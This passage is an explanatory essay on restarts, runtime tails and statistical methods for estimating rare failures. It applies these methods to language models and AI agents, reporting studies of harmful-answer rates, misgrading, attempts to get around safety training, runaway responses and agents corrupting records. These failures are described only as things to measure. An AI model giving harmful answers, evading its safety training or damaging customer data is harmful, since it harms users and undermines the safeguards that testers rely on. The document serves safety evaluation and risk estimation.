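Hoeffding's inequality also calls for more runs than necessary when a score is close to 0 or 1, as A's is. *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown, 2025) uses a tighter bound. With it, separating A from B would take roughly a fifth as many runs. The paper's tool for choosing settings starts with short caps and doubles them when they prove too short. In tests with four SAT solvers and 20 sets of formulas, it performed about as well as SMAC, a widely used tool that offers no guarantees. The user still has to choose a utility function,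 which the researchers acknowledge is not always easy.

### Restarting A or switching to B

A user who stops a slow run usually still wants an answer. Suppose the user stops A after 2 minutes and starts it again with fresh random numbers. Let E be the expected total time. With probability 0.999 the job takes 1 minute, and otherwise the user has lost 2 minutes and is back at the beginning:

E = 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (2 + E).

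Solving for E gives 1.001/0.999, or about 1.002 minutes. If the user switches to B instead, the expected time is

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (2 + 5) = 1.006 minutes.

Either way, A's slow runs now add less than half a second to the average job.

Restarts also make long waits much less likely. A job takes more than 4 minutes only if two runs in a row are slow, which happens once in a million jobs, and the probability falls by a factor of 1,000 with each further 2 minutes. For someone who starts 100 jobs on 100 machines and needs all the results, the expected wait falls from 953 minutes to about 1.2, well below B's 5 minutes.

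Switching to B takes about a quarter of a second longer per job than restarting A, but it still gives an answer after 7 minutes when the input makes A slow on every attempt. Switching is therefore the better choice for someone who doesn't know why A is slow, unless B is likely to be slow on the same jobs.

### When to restart

Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman (1993) settled much of the theory in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms*, showing that if the user knows the runtime distribution, the best rule is to use the same cap for every attempt. Ashur and Har-Peled (2025) give a short argument for this in *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe*. After a failed attempt, the user starts over with no new information, so the cap that was best for the first attempt is also best for the second.

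Let X be the running time and F the probability that a run finishes within t. With a restart at t, the expected total time is

f(t) = E[X | X ≤ t] + ((1 − F)/F) × t,

and the best cap is the t that makes f(t) smallest. The first term is the average length of a successful attempt. The second is the average number of failed attempts multiplied by the cost of each. Hoos and Stützle's estimate from capped runs is the same formula with measured values.

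The best cap for A is exactly 1 minute, which gives a mean of 1.001 minutes. A longer cap adds little to the mean, which is only 1.060 minutes even with a one-hour cap. But with a cap slightly under a minute, A would never finish, so 2 minutes is a sensible choice.

Restarts can even make an infinite mean finite. The Pareto method from the earlier example, with α = 0.5 and a minimum of 1 minute, has

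f(t) = (2√t − 1) / (1 − 1/√t),

which is smallest at about 2.9 minutes. Its mean with restarts is then 5.83 minutes, so B is still the better choice.

If a user who doesn't know the distribution doubles the cap after each failure, the expected time can be infinite. Ashur and Har-Peled give the example of a program that finishes in 1 second with probability 1/100 and otherwise runs forever. With a restart every second, it takes 100 seconds on average. With doubling, the expected time is infinite because the cap doubles with each attempt, while the chance that the attempt is needed falls by only 1%.

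Luby and colleagues proposed a universal sequence of caps instead:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

The user extends the universal sequence by repeating everything so far and then adding the next power of two. Long caps are rare enough that each length gets about the same total time. If the best fixed cap gives an expected time of T, the universal sequence takes expected time at most proportional to T log T. No other rule that works without knowledge of the program can improve on this by more than a constant factor. In the example with the 1-in-100 chance, the sequence takes about 315 seconds, roughly three times the optimum.

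The sequence would be a poor choice for A. If the caps are in seconds, the first cap longer than a minute is the 127th, at 64 seconds. By then the user has spent 384 seconds on attempts that couldn't succeed, so every job takes at least 7.4 minutes, longer than with B. A few trial runs would have shown that A usually takes a minute.

Ashur and Har-Peled add several rules. In the simplest, the user picks each cap at random, choosing t seconds with probability proportional to 1/t². With high probability this does as well as the universal sequence, up to a constant factor, and several machines can use it without keeping a shared count. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025) reports tests of these rules on robot path planners. The universal sequence worked well, and random caps did about as well.

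### How much restarts help

Gomes and colleagues found that restarts made backtracking searches up to 100 times faster on problems in planning, scheduling and circuit design. Based on their measurements without restarts, at least half of all attempts on the 11-by-11 grid would succeed within 1 backtrack, so restarting after 1 backtrack would cut the mean from at least 500 backtracks to at most 2. On the timetabling problem, restarting after 1,000 backtracks would cut the mean from at least 50,000 to at most 1,250. These figures leave out the time needed to start each attempt, which can use up much of the gain.

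Lorenz and Wörz (2022), in *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms*, proved that restarts reduce the mean runtime for long-tailed distributions in general, under mild technical conditions. In a long-tailed distribution, the probability that a run will last at least another hour approaches 1 as the time it has already lasted increases.

If the mean run time is infinite, restarting runs at any time limit that some runs can meet makes it finite. If the mean is finite, the proof uses the chance that an unfinished run will finish in the next moment. In a long tail this chance falls towards zero, so a run that has lasted long enough has more time left, on average, than a new run would need, and restarting saves time on average.

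The theorem guarantees that some cap helps, but the gain may be small. It is large for a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 minute and a mean of about 5, where restarting every 7 seconds lowers the mean to just under 1 minute. However, each job then takes about nine attempts on average, and if every attempt needed half a minute to start up, nearly the whole gain would disappear.

### Sending the job twice

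A user with a second machine can start another copy of the job without stopping the first. *The Tail at Scale* (Dean and Barroso, 2013) describes how Google does this. A web page may need answers from 100 servers and has to wait for the slowest. If each server takes more than a second for 1 request in 100, 63% of such pages take more than a second.

The remedy is to send a duplicate request to another server if the first has not responded after a short wait, and use whichever response arrives first. In one test, a program fetched 1,000 values from 100 servers and sent duplicates after 10 milliseconds. This cut the 99.9th percentile of the time to fetch all the values from 1,800 milliseconds to 74 and added only 2% more requests.

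The table compares the options for A and B. Times are mean minutes per job, and machine time includes the running time of every copy until the first one finishes.

| Rule | Wait, if slowness comes from chance | Machine time, if slowness comes from chance | Wait, if slowness comes from the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| A without a limit | 10.999 | 10.999 | 10.999 |
| Restart A after 2 minutes | 1.002 | 1.002 | slow jobs never finish |
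| Switch to B after 2 minutes | 1.006 | 1.006 | 1.006 |
| Add a second copy of A after 2 minutes | 1.012 | 1.023 | 10.999 |
| Start two copies of A at once | 1.010 | 2.020 | 10.999 |
| Start A and B at once | 1.004 | 2.008 | 1.004 |
| B alone | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Delaying the second copy of A by 2 minutes saves nearly half the machine time and hardly lengthens the wait. Of the options whose wait doesn't depend on the cause of the slowness, starting A and B together has the shortest, but it uses twice as much machine time as switching to B.

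Duplicates help little when both copies are slow for the same reason. If the whole network is congested, the second request will be slow too, and the extra traffic will make the congestion worse.

### When restarts fail

The universal sequence would eventually allow enough time for a job that is slow on every run. But if the caps are in minutes, the first one longer than 10,000 is 16,384, and the job would finish after about 166 days instead of a week. With one such job in 1,000, A's mean would rise from 11 minutes to about 240.

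A programmer can sometimes make slow runs depend on chance rather than on the input, as random pivots do in quicksort. Gomes and colleagues made a solver break ties at random, and on some runs it quickly solved formulas that had seemed exceptionally hard. The difficulty had come partly from the fixed order in which the solver made its choices. Without the added randomness, a restart would have repeated the same run.

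A restart also throws away useful work. Suppose a program's running time is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 minutes. Its mean is 5 minutes, but restarting the program every time a run reaches 5 minutes raises the mean to 7.5, because each stopped run would have finished within another 5 minutes. Ashur and Har-Peled note that never restarting is best when running times are spread evenly over a range.

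According to Hoos and Stützle, restarts help if a run's chance of finishing in the next step falls as the run continues, and they do harm if it rises. If the chance stays constant, as it nearly does for WSAT on a single formula, restarts make no difference.

Some programs can keep part of their work when a run is stopped. Ashur and Har-Peled suggest suspending a run at its cap and resuming it when the sequence next reaches a longer cap. Lorenz and Wörz point out that a local search with added redundant clauses can restart with a different set of those clauses and keep the values it has already assigned to the variables.

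Stopping a run doesn't undo damage it has already done, and restarting it can add to that damage. If a user stops a payment program after it has sent the money but before it has confirmed the transfer, the program may pay a second time when restarted. Duplicate requests are safe for looking up information, but before using them for payments or deletions, the user needs a way to prevent the same action from taking effect twice.

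### Testing with the limits used in practice

Without a time limit, A takes more than twice as long as B on average, but with a restart after 2 minutes it takes about a fifth as long, if its slowness comes from chance. A fair comparison therefore has to give each system the limits it will have in use, and respond the same way when a run reaches its limit. If users can choose the limit, each system should have the one that suits it. In Hoos and Stützle's comparison, the program that got stuck won only because it restarted so often.

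Limits can also make the test much shorter. If a proportion p of A's runs are slow and the user restarts after 2 minutes, the mean is

1 + 2p/(1 − p) minutes,

which equals B's 5 minutes when p is 2/3. A is therefore the better choice unless at least two-thirds of its runs are slow. If they were, three runs in a row would all be fast at most 1 time in 27, so three clean runs are enough to rule this out with 95% confidence. Without a cap, the tester needed 7,488. With a restart after an hour, the break-even probability is 1 in 16, and 47 clean runs are enough.

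The tester should also check that the cap stops the program. After three clean runs, up to 63% of A's runs could still be slow. If the share were that high and the cap failed to stop 1 slow run in 1,000, A's average would be about 17 minutes higher.

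## Estimating failures too rare to observe directly

A time limit can't undo a failure that does immediate damage, so testers need to know how often such failures occur. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a test for misgrading in which a safety-trained version of OpenAI's o4-mini had no failures in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the model could still misgrade as often as about once in 930 runs, and ruling out a rate above 1 in a million would take about 3 million runs without a failure.

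Testers can estimate rare failures with far fewer runs by making the failure common and correcting for that afterwards (importance sampling), approaching it in stages (splitting), or projecting from risks they can measure (extrapolation).

### Importance sampling

Suppose that A is slow only when three independent random choices all go wrong, each with probability 1/10. That gives the usual 1 slow run in 1,000. A tester changes the program so that each choice goes wrong half the time. Slow runs then make up 1/8 of all runs, which is (0.5/0.1)³ = 125 times their original share. To correct for this, the tester counts each one as 1/125, or 0.008, of a slow run.

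In 100 runs of the altered program, about 12.5 are slow, so the estimate is 12.5 × 0.008/100 = 0.001. Its typical error is about 26%. Reaching that precision without the alteration would take about 14,300 runs.

In general, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) × Σ wᵢIᵢ, with wᵢ = P(run i)/Q(run i),

where N is the number of runs of the altered system and Iᵢ is 1 if the event happened in run i and 0 otherwise. P and Q are the probabilities of that exact run in the original and the altered system, and their ratio wᵢ is the run's weight. The estimate is correct on average if the altered system can produce every run in which the event happens.

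The rarer the event, the more runs this method saves. For example, if an event has a probability of 1 in a million and the altered system makes every way it can happen 10,000 times as likely, it happens in 1 of every 100 altered runs, and each occurrence has a weight of 1/10,000. In 1,000 altered runs the event happens about 10 times, and the estimate is 10 × (1/10,000)/1,000, or 1 in a million. Plain sampling would need about 10 million runs to produce 10 events and give an equally precise estimate.

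### When the altered system misses some of the failures

Now suppose the same event can happen in two ways, each with a probability of 1 in 2 million. The altered system raises the probability of the first way to 1 in 100 and leaves the second unchanged. The first way then has a weight of 1/20,000, and the second a weight of 1.

In 1,000 altered runs, the first way happens about 10 times, which gives an estimate of 1 in 2 million, half the true probability. The second way has only a 1-in-2,000 chance of appearing at all, but if it does, it adds 1/1,000 to the estimate, making it about a thousand times too high. Over very many such tests, the estimates average out to the true probability, but nearly every one is too low by half. If the second way accounted for 99% of the probability, nearly every estimate would be too low by a factor of 100.

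Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, break the error into two parts. In relative terms, their formula is

(relative standard error)² = (1 − r + D)/(rN),

where r is the probability of the event in the altered system. D is zero if the alteration makes every way equally many times as likely, and grows as it favours some over others. With r = 0.01, D = 0 and N = 1,000, the error is 31%. In the example with two ways, D is about 5,000 and the error is about 22 times the true probability. Judged by its variance, the test is then worth only 2,000 plain runs instead of 10 million.

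The tester can't see this in the results. About ten events turn up, all with the same weight, and the usual calculation gives an error of 31%. The effective sample size, a common check on how unequal the observed weights are, would be perfect here. Yang and colleagues warn that such checks can look good while unobserved failures make D arbitrarily large. A's slow runs make the usual standard error misleading in the same way.

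### Language models

A language model writes a response one token at a time, choosing each at random from probabilities that depend on the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its weight is also a product, with one ratio per token. Small differences in the ratios therefore compound. If two responses are 50 tokens long and one has a ratio 10% higher at every token, its weight is about 117 times as large.

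In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first used plain sampling to see how much a small test can miss. They collected 10,000 responses from each of five open models to each of 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote only its most likely response, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 random responses per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Llama 3.1 8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B in small samples, but on more after about 1,000 responses per request.

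The researchers then sampled from altered versions of the models, which failed more often than the originals. To limit the weights, they mixed some of the original model's probabilities with the altered model's at every step. If the original's share of the mixture is one tenth, no token can have a weight above 10. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling with one-tenth to one-twentieth as many responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. The comparison with plain sampling is weak for failures that rare, because 10,000 plain responses contain only about one on average.

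Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, retrains a copy of the model to make the event common. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original, and the method adjusts the penalty according to how unequal the observed weights are. They tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion).

Most of these events were harmless and easy to check, such as whether a particular token appears in the 10, 30 or 50 tokens that follow "Once upon a time". At every step, the model assigns a probability to every token it might write next. The researchers added up these probabilities over many ordinary runs to measure how often a token would appear, even if it never appeared in those runs. These reference values were accurate to about 1%, even for the rarest events, which had a probability of about 1 in a billion.

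For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, in texts of 50 tokens, the method needed about 1,100 samples to get 95% of its estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability. Plain sampling would have needed about 92 million. Even counting the computing time to train the copy, the method was more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events this rare at all three text lengths.

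With only 128 samples after training, the 95th-percentile error for events below 1 in 10 million averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 15. An estimate this rough is enough to decide a comparison if the true probability is a thousand times below break-even, but not if it is within a factor of ten of break-even.

For more common events, training takes more compute than it saves. Iterative Unalignment used about 59 times as much compute as plain sampling to estimate how often three given words appear in a given order, an event with a probability of about 1 in 390. For a similar event with a probability of 1 in 800,000, plain sampling used 35 times as much compute as Iterative Unalignment. The savings were smaller when the words could come in any order, because the trained copy had to cover more ways for the event to happen. Errors were generally larger on Gemma-2 than on GPT-2.

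Comparing estimators has the same problem as comparing A with B, because a few estimates that are thousands of times too high can dominate the mean squared error. Yang and colleagues therefore report the 95th percentile of the error, which is much more stable but doesn't measure how bad the worst 5% of estimates are. In the example with two ways, the thousandfold overestimate occurs in only 1 test in 2,000, so it would not affect the 95th percentile.

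Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, estimated without training a new model how often TinyStories-8M, a small model that writes children's stories, produces one that is very hard to read. Their program cuts a story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that favours harder text. It repeats this with weaker and stronger versions of the rule, so that the samples cover the whole range from ordinary to extreme stories, and then combines the results.

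Yang and colleagues ran this method on their own events, with slightly more computing time than they gave Iterative Unalignment. It was accurate for moderately rare events but recorded no event with a probability below about 1 in 100,000. Yang and colleagues had developed a rival method, and Dorman and colleagues had not designed this one for the events tested.

### Reweighting on real programming errors

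Reichherzer and colleagues found a real case in which the altered model missed some of the failures. They studied versions of the model Qwen3-8B that had been trained further (fine-tuned) to write secure code. One task was to compare two secret codes without revealing anything through how long the comparison takes. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, which can stop at the first character that differs.

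The method, ALE, uses the change that fine-tuning made to the model's token probabilities. A parameter, α, is −1 for the fine-tuned model and 0 for the model before fine-tuning. Raising α above 0 moves the probabilities even further from those of the fine-tuned model and makes the failure more common. In the example, 124 of 1,024 programs failed at α = 4.5.

ALE then makes two estimates from the same 1,024 programs. One is ordinary importance sampling. The other assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate P changes along a straight line as the dial turns:

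ln P(β) ≈ ln P(α*) + s(β − α*),

where α* is the setting used for the measurement, β is the setting of interest, and s is the slope. The researchers obtain s by averaging how fast the log-probability of each failed program changes with the dial, so they need no second measurement. If s were 2, a failure rate of 12.1% at 4.5 would correspond to about 1 in 67,000 at 0. If s were 10% smaller, the answer would be about two and a half times higher.

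The straight-line estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts for 37 of 41 targets, down to rates of a few in 100,000. The table shows five of the twelve targets that involved whole functions. Its first column gives the share of the target model's observed failures that the altered model also wrote. A ratio of 1 means the estimate matched the direct count.

| Failures also written by the altered model | Failures in the direct count | Straight line ÷ direct count | Reweighting ÷ direct count |
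|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21 | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 5 | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 8 | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 90% | 20 | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 99% | 148 | 1.16 | 1.02 |

In the first row, reweighting gives an estimate almost 80 times too low because the altered model failed in different ways from the target. In the second row, one rare failure with a huge weight made the estimate 11 times too high. Reweighting is more accurate when the two models fail in the same ways, but the tester can't tell in advance whether they do. The first column comes from the large direct test that the method is meant to replace.

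A large gap between the two estimates is a warning, but agreement doesn't prove that they are right. In the third row, both are far too low. Some of the direct counts are also uncertain, and one based on 5 failures could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### Splitting

Splitting replaces one very rare event with a series of steps that are each fairly common. If the event requires passing levels 1 to m in order, its probability is

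P(event) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(level m | level m − 1),

where each factor after the first is the chance of passing a level for runs that have passed the one before.

In the earlier example, a run of the Pareto method lasts longer than x minutes with probability 1/√x. To estimate how often a run lasts longer than 1,000,000 minutes, a tester starts 100 runs and saves the state of the roughly 10 still going after 100 minutes. The tester continues each of these as ten copies with fresh random numbers. About 10 of the 100 copies are still going after 10,000 minutes, and the tester copies those in the same way. About a tenth of the new copies pass 1,000,000 minutes, so the estimated probability of a run that long is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 1,000.

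For an event with a probability of 1 in a million, the tester needs six steps, each with a probability of 1/10. If each step uses 1,000 runs and the best 100 carry over to the next, this takes 5,500 runs in total. The typical error would be about 23% if all the runs were independent. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million runs to reach the same error. The real error is larger than 23%, because copies share the early history of the run they came from. If an early mistake causes the longest runs and none of the first survivors contains it, none of their copies can contain it either.

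Splitting also needs a score for how close a run has come to the event. Elapsed time doesn't work for A, because every run looks the same for the first minute and the probability of running longer than that is already only 1 in 1,000. The tester would need to look inside the program, for example at how many of the three choices had gone wrong.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns such a score from labelled examples of failures and successes. The score measures how close a new input is to the known failures in a model's internal representation. On a program that reads handwritten digits, the average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than with a conventional score, even after the researchers tuned the latter.

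They also applied the method to attempts to get around a language model's safety training, using the internal states of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that judges whether conversations are safe. The score identifies failures imperfectly, so they correct the result with labelled data:

P(failure) = P(high score) × precision/recall.

Precision is the share of high-scoring cases that are failures, and recall is the share of failures that score high. If 1 case in 1,000 scores high, with 80% precision and 50% recall, the failure rate is 1 × 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or 1.6 in 1,000. The estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average when at least 1 user in 1,000 was hostile. But the reference values were uncertain by about 28% either way, so the method's true error could be much larger than 2.6%. Correcting for precision and recall also requires enough labelled failures to measure recall, which a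 tester who has seen no failures doesn't have.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses splitting to estimate how often a given token is a model's top choice, for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Earlier importance sampling methods search through possible input texts. For the rarest tokens, they often find no text that makes the token the top choice, and so return an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu instead search over numbers inside the model, which they can change in small steps. They draw their samples from a distribution fitted to those numbers, so a poor fit biases the estimate.

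The tests used models with one, two and four layers, far smaller than any in commercial use. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, splitting beat the strongest earlier method on two of the models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the earlier method could do better, because it tends to overestimate. The choice between estimators therefore depends on how harmful each kind of error is, just as the choice between A and B depends on the user's utility.

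### How often a response runs on too long

A language model's closest equivalent of a slow run is a very long response. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used splitting to estimate how often responses reach 20,000 tokens. Their method, RARETRAP, needs only the responses, so it also works on commercial models whose internals are hidden.

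A fixed rule generates each prompt, a string of tokens, from random numbers. RARETRAP starts with up to 1,000 prompts and keeps the 10% with the longest responses. It then makes small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts and keeps a change only if the new response is longer than the last threshold.

With Qwen3-14B, the longest tenth of the first responses exceeded 330 tokens. Among prompts whose responses passed that level, the longest tenth exceeded 562 tokens, and 39.4% of the responses above 562 reached the 20,000-token limit. The estimated probability that a response reaches the limit is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.394, or about 0.39%.

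The table gives results for six models on prompts from the same rule.

| Model | Intermediate thresholds, in tokens | Estimated share reaching 20,000 tokens | Responses used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | none needed | 100% | 200 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7,070 | 7.2% | 1,900 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning effort tested | 3,706 | 1.3% | 1,900 |
| Qwen3-14B | 330; 562 | 0.39% | 2,800 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 2,035; 3,652 | 0.13% | 2,800 |
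| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 878; 1,719; 8,118 | 0.034% | 3,700 |

Plain sampling with 3,700 prompts would have produced about one such response from Claude Sonnet 4.6, too few for a useful estimate. The figure for Claude partly reflects its provider's safety filter, which blocked 73% of the original prompts. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest responses, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance, so the user would have received no text.

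These percentages don't measure how often ordinary users would see a runaway response, because ordinary users don't send random strings. Changing the rule for generating the strings can also change the result greatly. For one Nemotron model, the share was 0.93% under one rule and 54.5% under another. Eshra and colleagues describe the probabilities as controlled measurements under a stated set of prompts and warn against reading them as rates in everyday use. In four settings where they also used plain sampling, the average RARETRAP estimate fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling, but they make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events.

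The open models in this study always chose the most likely next token, so each prompt gave the same response every time and restarts would not have helped. All the variation came from the input. Generation also stopped just above the threshold, so the study measures how often long responses occur but not how long they would have become.

### Extrapolation

A service that handles 100,000 requests will receive prompts more troublesome than any in a test of 1,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how troublesome the worst will be.

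For each test prompt, the researchers measure the probability p that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. This probability is usually very small but rarely zero. They convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, these scores should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. The researchers fit this line and extend it to much smaller shares.

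The result is a power law, though not for p itself. If p(n) is the probability that only 1 prompt in n exceeds, then

−ln p(n) = C × n^(−k),

with C and k taken from the fitted line. Suppose that 1 prompt in 100 has a p above 1 in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has a p above 1 in 10,000. In powers of ten, p has gone from −6 to −4, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies the exponent by 2/3.

| One prompt in | has a p above | In powers of ten |
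|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | −6 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −4 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | −2.67 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | −1.78 |

The last two rows are forecasts. A test of 1,000 prompts with one response each would almost certainly show no failures, but a service with 100,000 prompts can be expected to have one that fails about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues turn these forecasts into three measures of risk. The worst-query risk is the highest p among the n prompts. The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose p exceeds a chosen threshold. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if each prompt gets one response:

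1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if each prompt's probability of failure, p, is tiny. With 100,000 prompts that each have a p of 1 in 100,000, the chance is 63%.

The researchers tested the forecasts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, with questions about dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They reported 86% when using 900 prompts to forecast the worst among 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

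The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

Part of the reason is that the line depends on just ten prompts, so one unusual prompt can tilt it. A more basic problem is that the test may not include the kind of prompt that causes failures. If 1 prompt in 10,000 belongs to a separate, high-risk group, a test of 1,000 has a 90% chance of including none from that group, and the trend among the other prompts can't be used to estimate the group's risk. The same problem arises with A, because the ten longest of 100 ordinary runs all last 1 minute, and no line through them would predict a run of 10,000 minutes. The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution.

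In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific text instead of counting harmful responses, because they could compute it directly from the model's token probabilities. Importance sampling could give better estimates of p for the prompts in the test. Angell and colleagues combined the two approaches and report that their estimates for individual prompts accurately predicted both average and worst-case risk on new prompts. They also found that rewording a request could change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor predictor of the risk for another.

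### Finding a failure and knowing its frequency

People who test AI systems often search for a prompt that makes the system fail. Finding one proves the failure is possible, and may be all an engineer needs to fix the fault, but it doesn't show how often the failure happens. Suppose a search finds a job on which A takes a week. If users submit such a job once in 1,000 times, B is faster on average, but if they submit one only once in a million times, A is faster. The search would find the same job in both cases, so its result doesn't show which method is faster on average.

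A high failure rate in an altered system has the same limitation. The altered version of A was slow in 1 out of 8 runs, and the weights are needed to convert that rate to the original's 1 in 1,000.

Researchers can sometimes estimate how often a failure occurs without ever seeing it. Yang and colleagues did this by adding up the probabilities of tokens that never appeared. But such shortcuts exist only for simple events, and no similar sum gives the probability that an agent will delete the wrong database.

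### From short texts to long agent tasks

Eshra and colleagues studied GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the other 2026 studies used open models, many of them very small. Several held the prompt fixed and varied only the response. Yang and colleagues chose events whose probability they could verify, and point out that complex real failures have no known probabilities to check estimates against. None of the studies estimated how often an agent fails when it uses tools to work through a long task.

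Importance sampling is harder for long runs. The texts in the Iterative Unalignment tests had at most 50 tokens. If the ratios for two runs of 5,000 tokens differ by 1% in the same direction at every step, the runs' weights differ by a factor of about 4 × 10²¹, and a handful of runs would determine the whole estimate. The agent's tools don't make the weights differ more, because a tool responds to a given command with the same probabilities whichever model issued it, and those probabilities cancel in the ratio. The altered agent causes the failure far more often, so it has to run where it can do no real damage.

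Access to the model also limits the choice of method. Importance sampling and ALE need the token probabilities of both the original and the altered model, which customers of a commercial model may not have. Splitting can work from responses alone if some score rises as a failure gets closer. Response length is such a score, but for other failures there may not be one. For example, an agent about to delete the wrong files may show no sign of it until the final command.

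Errors in recognising failures matter more as the failures become rarer. In many tests, another program classifies each response as a failure or not. If it wrongly flags 1 harmless response in 10,000 and the true failure rate is 1 in a million, about 99% of the flagged responses are false alarms, and the estimate is about 100 times too high. Running more tests reduces the random error in the estimate but doesn't correct this bias. The tester has to check the flagged responses individually or define failure as an event that a program can verify exactly, such as the deletion of a file.

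## Comparing AI systems whose rare failures matter most

Suppose a company is choosing between two AI agents that process refunds. Agent A costs $2 less per task than agent B, but it may occasionally corrupt customer records, at a loss of $100,000 each time. If agent B never does this, agent A is cheaper on average only if it corrupts records in fewer than 1 in 50,000 tasks (2/100,000).

The company tries agent A on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, and sees no such failure in 2,000 runs. By the rule of three, the failure could still occur in up to 0.15% of tasks, which is 75 times the break-even probability. At that rate, the company would save $2 per task but lose an average of $150 per task to failures. Ruling out the break-even rate takes about 150,000 runs without a failure. The 2,000 runs are enough only if a failure costs less than about $1,300.

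The longer test costs $75,000 at 50 cents a run, which may be more than it is worth. A company with 10,000 refunds a year would save $20,000 a year with agent A, before counting any losses, so the test would use up almost four years of savings.

Agent B will probably fail sometimes too, so which agent does better on average depends on the difference between their failure rates. If agent B causes the same loss once in 100,000 tasks, agent A breaks even at 3 in 100,000. Telling those two rates apart takes about 785,000 runs of each agent, by the formula for comparing two methods.

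The required test also grows in proportion to the loss:

| Loss per failure | Break-even probability | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 in 500 | about 1,500 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | about 15,000 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 50,000 | about 150,000 |
| $1 million | 1 in 500,000 | about 1.5 million |
| $10 million | 1 in 5 million | about 15 million |

The number of tasks doesn't affect the break-even probability, but it affects how likely agent A is to cost more in total. The next table shows that chance when the failure rate is half the break-even probability, where agent A is cheaper on average, and when it is twice the break-even probability, where agent B is cheaper.

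| Tasks | Saved by agent A before losses | Chance that A costs more, at 1 failure in 100,000 | Chance that A costs more, at 1 failure in 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $2,000 | 1% | 4% |
| 100,000 | $200,000 | 8% | 76% |
| 1,000,000 | $2 million | 0.2% | over 99.9% |

A company with 1,000 tasks will probably save money with agent A at either rate. But if agent A's developer has 1,000 customers of that size and the higher rate is the true one, about 960 of them save $2,000 each and about 40 lose $100,000 each. Together the customers lose about twice as much as they save. At a still larger scale, Yang and colleagues point out that with a billion people running agents continuously, a one-in-a-billion failure would happen many times.

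### When every copy fails together

Suppose that 10,000 copies of agent A each do one task a day for 100 days, and that 1 task in 100,000 ends in the $100,000 failure. The expected number of failures is 10, which would cost $1 million, while the savings would be $2 million. If the failures are independent, their total cost is fairly predictable, with a standard deviation of about 3 failures, or $316,000.

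Now suppose the failures have a common cause, such as a faulty update. Each day there is a 1-in-100,000 chance that all 10,000 copies fail, and otherwise none does. The mean is still 10 failures in 100 days, but there is a 99.9% chance of no failures in that time and a 0.1% chance of a day that costs $1 billion. The standard deviation of the total cost is now about $32 million, 100 times as large as before.

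Between these extremes, dependence multiplies the standard deviation by

√(1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of copies that work at the same time and ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two of them. With 10,000 copies, a correlation of only 0.01 makes the standard deviation ten times as large.

Shared failures also make testing less informative. If the company collects its 150,000 clean runs by having 10,000 copies work for 15 days, it has observed only 15 days on which a shared failure could have happened. It can then conclude with 95% confidence that days with a shared failure make up less than about 18% of all days.

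Only the mean would matter to an owner who could absorb any loss. But a company worth $10 million can't pay for $1 billion in damage, so most of the loss would fall on its customers. The company can limit the damage from a shared failure on the first day to $10 million by giving each update to 100 copies first.

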